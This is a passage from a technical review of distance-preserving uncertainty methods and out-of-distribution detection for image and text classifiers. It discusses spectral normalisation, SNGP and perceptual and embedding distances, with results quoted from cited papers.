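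Smith and colleagues also searched for collapsed pairs. Their algorithm starts from an image and takes random steps, adjusting each one to change the features as little as possible. On CIFAR-10, it moved images by about 4.5 units, while the features moved by 0.89 with spectral normalisation at a limit of 0.9 and by 0.67 without it. Spectral normalisation seems to make collapse somewhat harder, although the two feature distances may not be comparable because different networks can have features on different scales.

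When the search could change only broad patterns, the features moved less, by 0.63 and 0.48, although according to the theory collapse should have been even harder. The search had evidently found images that violate the dominance condition in some intermediate layer. When Smith and colleagues enforced the condition by putting a low-pass filter after every block, the search could no longer find broad changes that left the features almost unmoved. The filters secure the guarantee only for broad patterns, however, and they had "a large cost in terms of accuracy", for which the paper gives no figure.

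### A penalty on the gradient

DUQ does not restrict the architecture. Van Amersfoort and colleagues add a penalty to its loss:

λ · (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)²

Here K_c measures how close the input's features are to the centre of class c, the gradient ∇ₓ describes how the sum of these values responds to small changes in the input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the gradient has length 1 and grows when it is longer or shorter, which discourages the network from being too sensitive or not sensitive enough to changes in the input. On the two-moons data, a one-sided version that penalises only long gradients was no better than no penalty, and both left patches of high confidence outside the crescents.

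On CIFAR-10, raising the full penalty's weight λ from 0 to 0.5 lowered DUQ's accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2% and raised its AUROC for detecting SVHN images from 0.861 to 0.927. An ordinary softmax network of the same design reached 94.1% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.906, so most of the AUROC gain only brought DUQ up to the softmax network's level. With the penalty, DUQ's AUROC was 0.021 higher than the softmax network's, and its accuracy was about one percentage point lower.

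For FashionMNIST against MNIST, AUROC rose from 0.948 without a penalty to 0.955 at λ = 0.05, with accuracy unchanged at 92.4%. Larger penalties lowered both, to 0.934 and 91.9% at the largest value, λ = 1. AUROC for detecting NotMNIST, a dataset of letters in various typefaces, stayed at 0.945. The best penalty strength therefore depends on which unfamiliar inputs the network must detect, and those are usually unknown in advance. For CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the λ at which the network's uncertainty best separated correct from incorrect predictions on familiar images.

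Van Amersfoort and colleagues suggest that the penalty helped more on CIFAR-10 because its classes are more varied, which makes the network more likely to collapse differences within a class. It is less clear why the penalty helps at all. The gradient of a single number points in one direction, and the penalty has no effect on directions at right angles to it. For a CIFAR-10 image, there are 3,071 independent directions of this kind. In the earlier example with two variables, a gradient of length 1 could lie entirely along x1 and leave the network insensitive to x2. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation speculative. They also tried penalising the gradients of the features themselves, which is closer to the stated aim, but the results on larger datasets were unsatisfactory.

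### Residual connections, reconstruction and colour

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, compared networks with no residual connections, with residual connections alone, and with both residual connections and spectral normalisation. They tested DUE and a second method, NatPN, which estimates how densely the training features surround a new input's features. On toy data with two clusters, residual connections contributed most to preventing collapse. Loosening the limit on stretching gave much the same result as using residual connections alone.

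They also tried training a second network to reconstruct the input from the features. In principle, this forces the features to retain information without requiring a choice of distance. On the toy data, the features still collapsed to a line. Detection improved slightly on MNIST but not on CIFAR-100, and the reconstructed photographs lacked detail. One likely reason is that the reconstruction loss covers only training images, so it doesn't constrain how the features treat unfamiliar ones.

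The experiments also show the conflict between sensitivity and invariance. Adding both residual connections and spectral normalisation improved detection on simple datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or a set of tissue images. It also lowered accuracy on inputs whose appearance had changed, as when networks trained on grey MNIST digits classified coloured ones. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that a constrained network has to represent colour, which interferes with classification because the network was not trained to disregard it.

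In these experiments, the network was supposed to ignore colour as nuisance variation in the accuracy test, but to flag the coloured digits, along with other unfamiliar inputs, in the detection test. A separate uncertainty output, as in the previous section, could in principle satisfy both tests by letting the system label a red 7 correctly and also report that its colour is new.

Pretraining had a larger effect than any of these constraints. For NatPN with a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100, pretraining on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100 raised accuracy from 76.3% to 84.2% and average AUROC from 0.769 to 0.891. Better features can therefore improve both without a trade-off, although pretraining on a million varied photographs also exposes the network to more of the content that the test counts as unfamiliar.

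### Whether the uncertainty predicts errors

A useful uncertainty estimate should rise under covariate shift when the predictions become less reliable, not merely because the inputs look different. Postels and colleagues tested this by corrupting images with noise, blur and similar changes at five levels of severity, and measuring how well each method's uncertainty separated wrong predictions from correct ones. They ran a similar test on simulated driving scenes with changing light and rain, where the network labels every pixel. In the table, AUROC is the probability that a random wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a random correct one.

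| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Simulated driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary softmax | 0.782 | 0.854 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.467 |
| Ensemble of separately trained networks | 0.850 | 0.863 |

DDU, Mukhoti and colleagues' method, uses spectral normalisation and then measures how densely the training features surround an input's features. On the driving scenes, its uncertainty was slightly worse than chance at identifying errors. The features reflected the change in the scene, but that change poorly predicted whether the labels were wrong. SNGP did better, probably because its uncertainty comes from the predicted class probabilities and not from feature density alone. Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP consistently outperforms the ordinary softmax, but on the driving scenes the two were practically equal.

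A stronger constraint did not reliably give better uncertainty estimates either. In a test on rotated digits, stronger DUQ penalties went with worse estimates (a correlation of −0.83 between penalty strength and uncertainty quality). Among the methods tested, only a reconstruction-based one showed a clear positive relationship. These results are compatible with the gain on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, because greater sensitivity can help a network tell house numbers from animals and vehicles while making its uncertainty estimates less informative about rotated digits.

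### Tests from 2026

The experiments above date from 2020 to 2023, and most used small images. A more recent test agrees with them. In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a small convolutional network on five CIFAR-10 classes: one plain, one with spectral normalisation, and one with both spectral normalisation and a residual connection. They used the other five classes and SVHN as unfamiliar inputs. They then froze each network, trained 32 output layers on its features, and measured uncertainty by how much these layers disagreed.

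Spectral normalisation alone changed AUROC from 0.637 to 0.638 for the held-out classes and from 0.676 to 0.641 for SVHN. Adding the residual connection raised these figures to 0.659 and 0.737. This fits Charpentier and colleagues' finding that residual connections matter more than spectral normalisation. But accuracy also rose, from 80.2% in the plain network to 84.0% in the network with both changes, so the AUROC gain may come from generally better features rather than from preserved distances.

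By contrast, a detector that used no labels got worse. It measured how strongly an input's features extend in directions where the training features barely vary. Its AUROC for SVHN fell from 0.305 in the plain network to 0.202 in the network with both changes, which means it usually ranked house numbers as more familiar than the classes the network had learned. A network's constraints can therefore help one detector and harm another that uses the same features.

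Gillis and colleagues also examined smoothness in larger networks, comparing a standard network with three trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to images, a method that strongly smooths a network. With the same ensemble of output layers, AUROC against SVHN was 0.922 for the standard network and between 0.836 and 0.875 for the others. More smoothness therefore does not by itself improve detection, but the experiment does not establish that smoothness caused the lower AUROC, because the smoother networks were also less accurate, at 87% to 90% compared with 95%.

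SNGP has done better on tabular data. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated target values from random functions. Because they knew how the functions had been drawn, they could calculate how uncertain a model should be at each input. Of 17 methods, SNGP and a Gaussian process applied to the raw inputs came closest to the correct uncertainty.

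The ranking compares complete methods, so it does not show how much preserving distance contributed to SNGP's rank. The test also somewhat favours distance-based methods, because one of its three families of random functions was Gaussian processes, in which nearby inputs tend to have similar targets. Preserving distance between raw inputs is a sensible aim when the targets depend on that distance.

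## Whether pixel distance measures novelty in images

Spectral normalisation acts on the Euclidean distance between the pixel values of two images, which can be a poor measure of how much their content differs. For example, a 28 by 28 pixel image might show a white vertical line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, on a black background, with black as 0 and white as 1. Most people would read it as the digit 1. The table gives the distance from this image to several altered versions.

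| Change | Distance from the original | Still a 1? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move the line one pixel to the right | √40 ≈ 6.3 | Yes |
| Move the line ten pixels to the right | √40 ≈ 6.3 | Yes |
| Add a bar of eight white pixels at the top left, making a 7 | √8 ≈ 2.8 | No |
| Reduce the contrast, so that black is 0.1 and white is 0.9 | 0.1 × 28 = 2.8 | Yes |
| Erase the line | √20 ≈ 4.5 | No |
| Replace every pixel with a random value | about 16 | No |

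Moving the line by one pixel turns 20 white pixels black and 20 black pixels white, so it produces more than twice the distance that adding the bar to make a 7 does. Moving the line ten pixels produces the same distance as moving it one, because the old and new lines don't overlap in either case. An empty image is closer to the original than a shifted copy is. Only the random image is at about the distance one would want.

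A network that closely preserves these distances will reproduce their errors. Under the bi-Lipschitz condition, shifting the line must move the features by at least 6.3 × L1, while adding the bar can move them by at most 2.8 × L2. So the 7 can end up further from the original in feature space than the shifted 1 only if L2/L1 exceeds √5, about 2.2.

### When a distance disagrees with the labels

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give this problem a formal definition. They assume an oracle O that returns the true label of any image, or a separate "garbage" label if the image belongs to no class. In practice, the oracle is a group of people. A distance is aligned with the oracle if, for every image x, all images with the same label are closer to x than any image with a different label:

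if O(x1) = O(x) and O(x2) ≠ O(x), then dist(x, x1) < dist(x, x2).

A single exception makes the distance misaligned. In the example above, x1 is the shifted line and x2 is the 7.

Tramèr and colleagues found similar exceptions in photographs from ImageNet. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple moved one photograph by a Euclidean distance of 19, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry moved another by 22. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1, a distance of 19 can come from changing every value by about 0.05, or from changing only the values in a 22-by-22-pixel patch by 0.5 each. The same problem will arise in any dataset that contains small objects.

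Other simple distances fail in similar ways. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Co and colleagues that gave a photograph of a cat the appearance of a shower curtain by changing each pixel value by at most 16/255, about 6% of its range. Random changes of that size had no such effect.

### Networks made robust within a pixel distance

Misalignment affects networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause an error. Training usually aims to keep the network's answer constant within some radius ε of each training image, on the assumption that the true label is constant there too.

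Let ε* be the distance from an image to the nearest image with a different label. If the distance is misaligned at the original image, some image with the same label lies further away than ε*. Training a network to give the same answer everywhere within a fixed radius of the original then can't prevent both kinds of error. If the radius is below ε*, the network may still get the further image wrong. If the radius is above ε*, the network gives the original image's answer to an image with a different label.

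Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust over large radii. They altered 100 test digits within fixed limits and asked 40 people to label the results. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new digit. Changing about 26 of the 784 pixels succeeded for 55 of the 100 images. Changing any number of pixels by up to 0.4 each succeeded for 37. Edits made by hand within that same limit succeeded for 88% of a set of images.

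They then checked how often networks agreed with the new human labels. All six networks classified 99% of the unaltered digits correctly. On the successful images with few changed pixels, an ordinary network agreed with people 80% of the time, compared with 27% to 58% for five robust networks. On those with changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, the ordinary network agreed 51% of the time and the robust networks 8% to 27%. Agreement also fell as the radius used in training grew.

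Another network came with a mathematical proof that at least 87% of its test predictions were correct and would stay the same under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On 100 images altered automatically within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%, about the rate expected from guessing. The proof is valid, but under its definition the correct answer is always the original image's label, and people often no longer saw that digit in the altered image.

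*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler example. Suppose a network first makes every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. This step removes most small changes, so the network is very robust to them. But a drawing that people read as a 4 can become identical to a 1 if the strokes that distinguish it from a 1 are fainter than 0.5.

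These results are evidence against using a pixel radius to decide which images are equivalent, but they do not show that robust networks have collapsed features. Tramèr and colleagues studied only final predictions, on images chosen to expose errors. They cite evidence that robust networks are less likely than ordinary ones to give nearly the same class scores to images of different classes, and that ordinary networks often have excessively invariant features.

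### Why training data can hide the problem

A network can ignore changes that alter the label and still do well on a test set that contains no such changes. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. The true class z is −1 or 1 with equal probability. One input, x1, equals z/2 and so always reveals the class. A second input, x2, equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2 and −z otherwise. The remaining inputs are noisy and individually almost uninformative.

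In the real world k might be 100, so x2 matches the class only 50.5% of the time. But people who assemble datasets tend to remove unusual examples, which strengthens accidental correlations. If k is 1.1 in the resulting dataset, a classifier that uses only x2 is about 95% accurate. Changing every input by up to 0.99 cannot change its prediction, because x2 is always −1 or 1. Yet shifting x1 by slightly more than 0.5 changes the true class.

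Tramèr and colleagues call features like x2 overly robust. In MNIST, for example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 predicts the digit 8 fairly well, even when pixels change by up to 0.4. It would presumably predict poorly for handwriting in general.

The model also shows why Euclidean distance is a poor measure of importance. The two values of x2 are 2 apart and those of x1 are 1 apart, so changing x2 adds four times as much to the squared distance as changing x1, although only x1 determines the class.

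If the designer knows that x2 is irrelevant, randomising it during training forces the classifier to rely on x1. Tramèr and colleagues did the equivalent on MNIST by rotating and shifting the training digits. For the same radius, these networks agreed with people more often on the altered images, although those trained for large radii still did worse than an ordinary network. The improvement came from the knowledge that small rotations and shifts leave a digit's label unchanged, which pixel distance does not capture.

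### How good a distance novelty detection needs

Tramèr and colleagues prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance, a classifier could store one correctly labelled image of each class and give every new image the label of the nearest stored one. If the new image shows a 3, alignment guarantees that the stored 3 is closer than any other stored digit, so ten stored images would be enough to classify every legible digit correctly. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides an aligned distance, which is 0 between images with the same label and 1 between images with different labels.

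This is a strong argument against expecting any simple formula to match human labels exactly, but a weaker one against novelty detection, which can work with a much coarser distance. A detector that measures distance to the nearest training image is useful as long as most unfamiliar images are further from their nearest training image than most familiar images are from theirs. This doesn't have to be true of every image someone could construct. Even at an AUROC of 0.95, one in 20 familiar-unfamiliar pairs is in the wrong order.

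If the training set in the line example contains the line at every horizontal position, a shifted line is at distance 0 from its nearest neighbour, while the 7 is still 2.8 away and the empty image 4.5 away. Pixel distance then ranks all three correctly. But covering every kind of nuisance variation this way soon becomes impractical. With 20 horizontal positions, five vertical positions, 30 slants and five thicknesses, there are already 15,000 versions of one digit.

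A distance that aligns with the labels can also be inadequate for detecting novelty. If the task has a single class for dogs, the distance derived from a perfect classifier is zero between a familiar breed and one absent from training, so a detector using that distance could never flag the new breed.

### What happens in high dimensions

A common objection to distance-based methods is that all distances become similar in high dimensions. Suppose images consist of n values, each drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The squared difference between two such values averages 1/6, so the typical distance between two images is √(n/6), which grows with n, while the standard deviation stays at about 0.24. With two values per image, the average distance is 0.52, and the standard deviation is nearly half of that. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 values, which raises the average distance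 to 22.6 and makes the standard deviation only about 1% of it.

Among 50,000 random images of this size, the nearest to a new one would be about 21.7 away and the farthest about 23.6. A Gaussian process with a length scale of 22.6 would give them kernel values of 0.63 and 0.58, so it would treat the two almost alike. Liu and colleagues cite the curse of dimensionality, the difficulty of learning from data with many dimensions, as a reason to put a feature extractor before the Gaussian process.

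Photographs are not random in this way. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a photograph has far fewer independent directions of variation than pixel values. Concentration can even help a detector, because a small change is easier to notice when distances otherwise vary little. Suppose two colour photographs of the same scene, each 32 by 32 pixels, differ only by independent camera noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value. Their squared distance averages 61 and typically varies by only about 1.6. If a new object in one photograph covers 5 by 5 pixels and changes each of their values by 0.5, it adds almost 19 to the squared distance, about 12 times the typical variation.

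Nuisance variation that affects many pixels together is harder to handle because it does not average out. Brightening the whole photograph by 0.08 also adds almost 20 to the squared distance, slightly more than the new object does. A change in camera position can add far more. Pixel distance is therefore most useful where position and lighting are nearly constant, as with a fixed camera above a conveyor belt.

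### The claim that the bounds preserve meaning

Liu and colleagues argued in the 2020 SNGP paper that the bi-Lipschitz condition usually preserves a "semantically meaningful distance" rather than a naive one such as pixel distance. They reasoned that the upper bound suppresses meaningless disturbances and the lower bound preserves meaningful changes.

But bounds on pixel distance depend only on the size of a change. They guarantee a larger response to a meaningful change than to a meaningless one only if the meaningful change is more than L2/L1 times as large. This ratio is 19 for a single residual block with a stretch limit of 0.9. The two changes in the goldfinch example are the same size, so no choice of L1 and L2 can provide the guarantee.

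The 2022 version is more cautious. It says that the condition usually preserves "a meaningful distance", and no longer contrasts this with pixel distance. In the discussion, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that spectral normalisation appears to act on a surface-level distance, and they ask what this implies for a semantic one. Their answer can be written in terms of ρ, the ratio of semantic to pixel distance for a given pair of images. If the network satisfies the bi-Lipschitz condition for pixel distance, then

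(L1/ρ) · d_semantic ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ (L2/ρ) · d_semantic.

A bound therefore holds for every pair with a positive, finite ρ, but its constants vary between pairs. Let L1 be 0.5 and L2 be 2, and suppose the pineapple and the noise both have a pixel distance of 19, but the pineapple has a semantic distance of 19 and the noise has one of 0.19. The constants are then 0.5 and 2 for the pineapple, and 50 and 200 for the noise. In both cases, the inequality allows any feature distance between 9.5 and 38, so it gives no reason to expect a larger response to the pineapple.

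The original claim would hold if ρ were nearly the same for all the images given to the network. It could also hold because of training, since a network with L2 much larger than L1 can shrink irrelevant differences and enlarge relevant ones. The distance would then be meaningful because of the labels or other knowledge used in training, and the bounds would only limit how far training can distort pixel distance.

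Results in the 2022 paper fit this second explanation. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a Gaussian process output layer but no spectral normalisation had an AUROC of 0.964 against SVHN and 0.902 against CIFAR-100. Adding spectral normalisation gave 0.960 and 0.902. Training SNGP on images altered in ways that keep their labels raised these figures to 0.976 and 0.925.

Spectral normalisation can still help where good label-preserving alterations are hard to find, as with DNA sequences. Liu and colleagues trained networks on sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on 60 others. Adding spectral normalisation to the Gaussian process layer raised AUROC from 0.654 to 0.672. This small gain suggests that a loose guarantee about surface distance can be useful when no better information is available.

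### Distances learned from human judgements

Another option is to replace pixel distance with a distance that matches human perception. The most widely used is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It runs both images through a trained network, usually an image classifier, and compares the features at each position in several layers. The distance is a weighted average of the differences.

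Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights using BAPPS, a new dataset of 484,000 human judgements. In the main task, people saw a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted versions, and chose the version closer to the original. The distortions included blur, noise, compression, colour changes and the errors of image-processing software. The researchers kept the patches small so that people would judge low-level appearance and pay less attention to what the image showed. Zhang and colleagues point out that similarity has no single meaning, since a red circle resembles a red square in colour and a blue circle in shape.

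LPIPS matches these judgements only modestly better than pixel distance. Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, report agreement scores of 68.6% for LPIPS and 62.9% for Euclidean distance on BAPPS images of 256 by 256 pixels. They also found that people judged an image and a copy shifted by one pixel to be the same in 80.7% of cases, compared with 93.3% for pairs of identical images.

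Ghildyal and Liu then shifted both distorted versions of each BAPPS image, but not the original, and counted how often this changed which version was closer to the original under each distance. For 64-by-64-pixel images, a three-pixel shift changed the closer version in 28.8% of cases with Euclidean distance and 9.7% with LPIPS. PIM, a distance from *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020), had the lowest rate, 4.4%. PIM was trained on neighbouring video frames, which often contain small shifts, so its training included examples of the variation it needed to ignore.

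More recent distances do better. Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, tested 17 of them on four collections of distorted photographs that people had rated. The table shows how well four of these distances matched the ratings overall, and how often each gave the better score to the version people preferred when two versions of a photograph had almost the same pixel error.

| Distance | Average rank correlation with human ratings | Agreement when pixel errors are nearly equal |
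| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel error | 0.760 | 48.7% |
| LPIPS | 0.802 | 65.3% |
| DISTS, also fitted to human judgements | 0.900 | 74.4% |
| JLD | 0.926 | 76.0% |

The correlation of 0.760 means pixel error is a reasonable rough guide when some distortions are much larger than others. When the distortions are similar in size, pixel error does no better than chance. In one example, people rated a brightened photograph 4.4 out of 5 and a blurred one 1.2, although both had the same pixel error.

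A distance fitted to human judgements can also become less accurate when conditions differ from those of the original experiment. When Saini and colleagues doubled the resolution of one image collection from 256 to 512 pixels, the correlation with human judgements fell from 0.757 to 0.661 for LPIPS and from 0.815 to 0.717 for DISTS. *CLPIPS* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that existing measures agree only moderately with people's similarity rankings when users repeatedly revise a prompt to regenerate an image.

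These tests compare an image with altered versions of itself, so they do not measure novelty. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses BAPPS as a benchmark of low-level similarity. Photographs of the same dog at noon and at dusk can look very different, while an unfamiliar breed can look much like a familiar one in the same pose and light. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites evidence that features from more accurate classifiers can match human perceptual judgements less well, so better recognition of content does not necessarily improve a perceptual distance.

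A perceptual distance also has to ignore many changes, which conflicts with the original reason for preserving distance. JLD starts from features in an early layer of DINOv2 and keeps only the 64 directions, out of 384, that most affect the network's output. Saini and colleagues calculate that at least 89% of the independent directions in which an image's pixels can change leave the main part of the distance unchanged, to a first approximation. A feature extractor that preserved this distance could also ignore those changes, including any that distinguish an unfamiliar object but have little effect on DINOv2's output.

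## Distance and novelty in text

Pixel distance is easy to define because an image is already a list of numbers, but words are discrete. The obvious way to turn them into numbers is to give each word in the vocabulary its own coordinate, with a 1 for that word and zeros elsewhere. Every pair of different words is then √2 apart, so "storm" is as far from "hurricane" as from "parcel". To get a more useful distance, a designer has to compare strings, word vectors or sentence embeddings, and this choice largely determines which sentences count as similar.

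### Strings, word vectors and sentence embeddings

Edit distance is the smallest number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into another. Suppose a user of the weather chatbot types "Wake me if a storm is coming". The table compares this message with three others, ignoring capitals and punctuation and counting "don't" as one word.

| Message | Relation to the original | Word edits |
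| --- | --- | --- |
| If a storm is coming, wake me | Paraphrase | 4 |
| Don't wake me if a storm is coming | Negation | 1 |
| Kindly rouse me should a storm approach | Same request, formal register | 5 |

The paraphrase takes four edits because both words of "wake me" must be deleted from the front and added at the end. The formal version keeps only "me", "a" and "storm". The message with the opposite meaning is one edit away, and so is "Wake me if a parcel is coming", which a weather service can't handle. As with pixel distance, a feature extractor that closely preserved edit distance would reproduce these errors.

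Word vectors are lists of numbers learned from the contexts in which words occur. "Storm" and "hurricane" end up close together, but so do many opposites, such as "always" and "never", because people use them in similar sentences. The simplest way to compare whole sentences is to average their word vectors. This ignores word order, so the paraphrase in the table is at distance zero from the original, as it should be. But "the dog bit the man" is also at distance zero from "the man bit the dog". Averaging also dilutes small changes, so adding "don't" to a seven-word message moves the average only an eighth of the way toward the vector for "don't".

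*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which averaging a text's tokens completely hides the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. Each text has two tokens, the words or word pieces that a language model processes. In familiar texts one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1), while in unfamiliar texts they lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). No unfamiliar token is close to a familiar one, but every text's average is close to (0, 0).

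A sentence embedding is a single vector that a trained network produces for a whole sentence. Developers usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. For vectors of length 1, the Euclidean distance is √(2(1 − cosine)), so a cosine of 0.96 corresponds to a distance of about 0.28. Which sentences end up close depends on the examples used in training. Training a network to find documents on the same subject may do little to separate "wake me for storm warnings" from "don't wake me for storm warnings", since both have the same subject.

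### What SNGP can preserve in a language model

Liu and colleagues want SNGP to preserve similarity of meaning between sentences, and they explicitly reject edit distance. But spectral normalisation doesn't act on either measure. Their text experiment uses BERT, a pretrained language model that looks up a learned vector for each token and then transforms the sequence of vectors in its layers. Constraints on those layers can at most preserve a position-by-position distance between such sequences. Under that distance, replacing "storm" with "parcel" changes one position, while putting "don't" at the front shifts every later word and changes almost every position.

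The guarantee is also weaker for BERT than for a simple residual network. The argument for spectral normalisation applies to corrections that consist of a weight matrix followed by a simple nonlinearity. An attention layer mixes the vectors of different words in proportions that depend on the words, so limiting its weight matrices alone does not limit how far it can stretch distances. The features' sensitivity to meaning probably comes mostly from pretraining, which Liu and colleagues describe as a source of outside knowledge about which examples are similar.

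They tested SNGP on CLINC, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant. The networks learned to recognise 150 kinds of request, called intents, and then had to detect 1,500 requests that fitted none of them. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC for out-of-scope queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain BERT | 96.5% | 0.897 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 95.4% | 0.922 |
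| Gaussian process output layer only | 95.9% | 0.941 |
| SNGP (both) | 96.6% | 0.969 |
| Ensemble of ten plain networks | 97.5% | 0.964 |

Adding spectral normalisation to the Gaussian process layer raised AUROC for detecting out-of-scope queries by 0.028, but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. The gain on text is some of the best evidence that SNGP is useful in practice. It is weaker evidence that SNGP preserves distance in meaning, because out-of-scope queries tend to differ from the training requests in both subject and vocabulary, and the experiment does not separate the two.

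A better pretrained model can have a similar effect. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on only ten examples per CLINC intent. Softmax confidence alone reached an AUROC of 0.953. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the nearest class centre relative to the spread of the features in each direction, reached 0.961. The training procedures differ too much for an exact comparison with SNGP, but softmax confidence did much better here than in the BERT experiment.

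Talur and colleagues also found that good features are not enough if the detector's estimate of their spread is inaccurate. On another set of requests, they trained a network on five examples per intent and left its features unchanged. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.850 when they estimated the spread from 60 sentences and 0.989 when they used about 30,000.

### Background shift and semantic shift

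In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) tested changes of subject and changes of style separately. They divide a text's features into semantic features, which correlate with the label, and background features, which are independent of it. A background shift is roughly a surface change, but it can include a new subject. Moving from film reviews to restaurant reviews is a background shift for a classifier that judges whether a review is positive, but it would be a semantic shift for one that sorts reviews by subject.

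They compared a detector that used the softmax confidence of a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier with one that used the perplexity of GPT-2, fine-tuned on the familiar texts. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts each successive token. The table shows both detectors' AUROC on four of the 14 dataset pairs.

| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Shift | Confidence | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
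| Five news categories | 36 other news categories | Semantic | 0.789 | 0.602 |
| Four classes of Wikipedia article | Ten other classes | Semantic | 0.888 | 0.754 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Reviews of businesses (Yelp) | Background | 0.575 | 0.987 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs from other genres (MNLI) | Background | 0.756 | 0.967 |

Confidence did better than perplexity on both semantic shifts, but perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts. This makes sense because confidence depends mainly on the features that predict the label, while perplexity depends on every token.

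A detector that catches a background shift isn't necessarily useful, though. The film-review classifier was 94.4% accurate on Yelp, slightly better than its 93.8% on film reviews, so flagging the Yelp reviews would have been a false alarm. The SNLI classifier's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 77.9% on MNLI, so a warning would have been justified. Perplexity gave a high AUROC in both cases, so it couldn't distinguish the harmless shift from the harmful one.

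Both detectors did badly on small edits that changed the meaning. When people reversed the sentiment of film reviews with as few changes as possible, confidence had an AUROC of 0.637 and perplexity 0.535. In another test, each input was a pair of sentences that differed by an antonym. Perplexity's AUROC was 0.045, so it nearly always ranked the unfamiliar pairs as more familiar than ordinary ones. The second sentence repeated most of the first, and language models predict repetition easily. A simple word-count classifier trained on these pairs reached 0.973, so the inputs contained enough information to detect them.

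These results come from models that are now several generations old, but other detectors had some of the same difficulties. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran et al., 2023) tested eight methods and found background shift and shuffled word order particularly hard. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) introduced a detector based on how smoothly features change from one layer to the next. It did best on background shift, where some other methods were worse than chance, but did poorly on semantic shift.

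### Negation, changed facts and paraphrase

Sentence embeddings still handle small changes in meaning poorly. *Focus On Facts* (2026) compares a text with a rewrite that keeps the facts but changes the wording, and with a near-copy that changes one fact or logical relation. An embedding model with 80 million parameters placed the faithful rewrite closer to the original than the near-copy in 0.42% of cases. Training on examples of both kinds raised this to 29.37%. Larger models may do better.

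The error can also occur when the harmless change is small. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with SONAR, another embedding model. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about funding gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave a higher similarity of 0.98.

But these comparisons don't show that embeddings ignore meaning, because a faithful rewrite often changes far more words than a negation does. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tried to separate the effects of meaning and word overlap. In naturally written examples, an instruction and its reversal had about 72% of their distinct words in common, compared with 6% for an instruction and a full rewrite that kept its meaning. When Frias compared such reversals and rewrites, the AUROC for identifying which pairs agreed in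 meaning was at most 0.04 for all nine embedding configurations on both tasks.

Frias then held the overlap in wording constant, and AUROC rose to between 0.44 and 0.82. The two best configurations reached 0.79 to 0.90 at distinguishing complete reversals from paraphrases with the same overlap. So some embeddings reflect reversals, but differences in wording can easily outweigh them. The test had only ten pairs of each kind per task and a single annotator, so the ranking of individual models is uncertain.

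Frias also audited a deployed check meant to detect rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning. It raised an alarm when cosine similarity fell below 0.60, and it missed all 56 changes in meaning. In one case, the original instruction was to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness, and the rewrite was to administer it, but the pair scored 0.96. A stricter threshold would have helped little, because the altered instructions scored between 0.83 and 1.00 and the faithful rewrites between 0.87 and 0.99.

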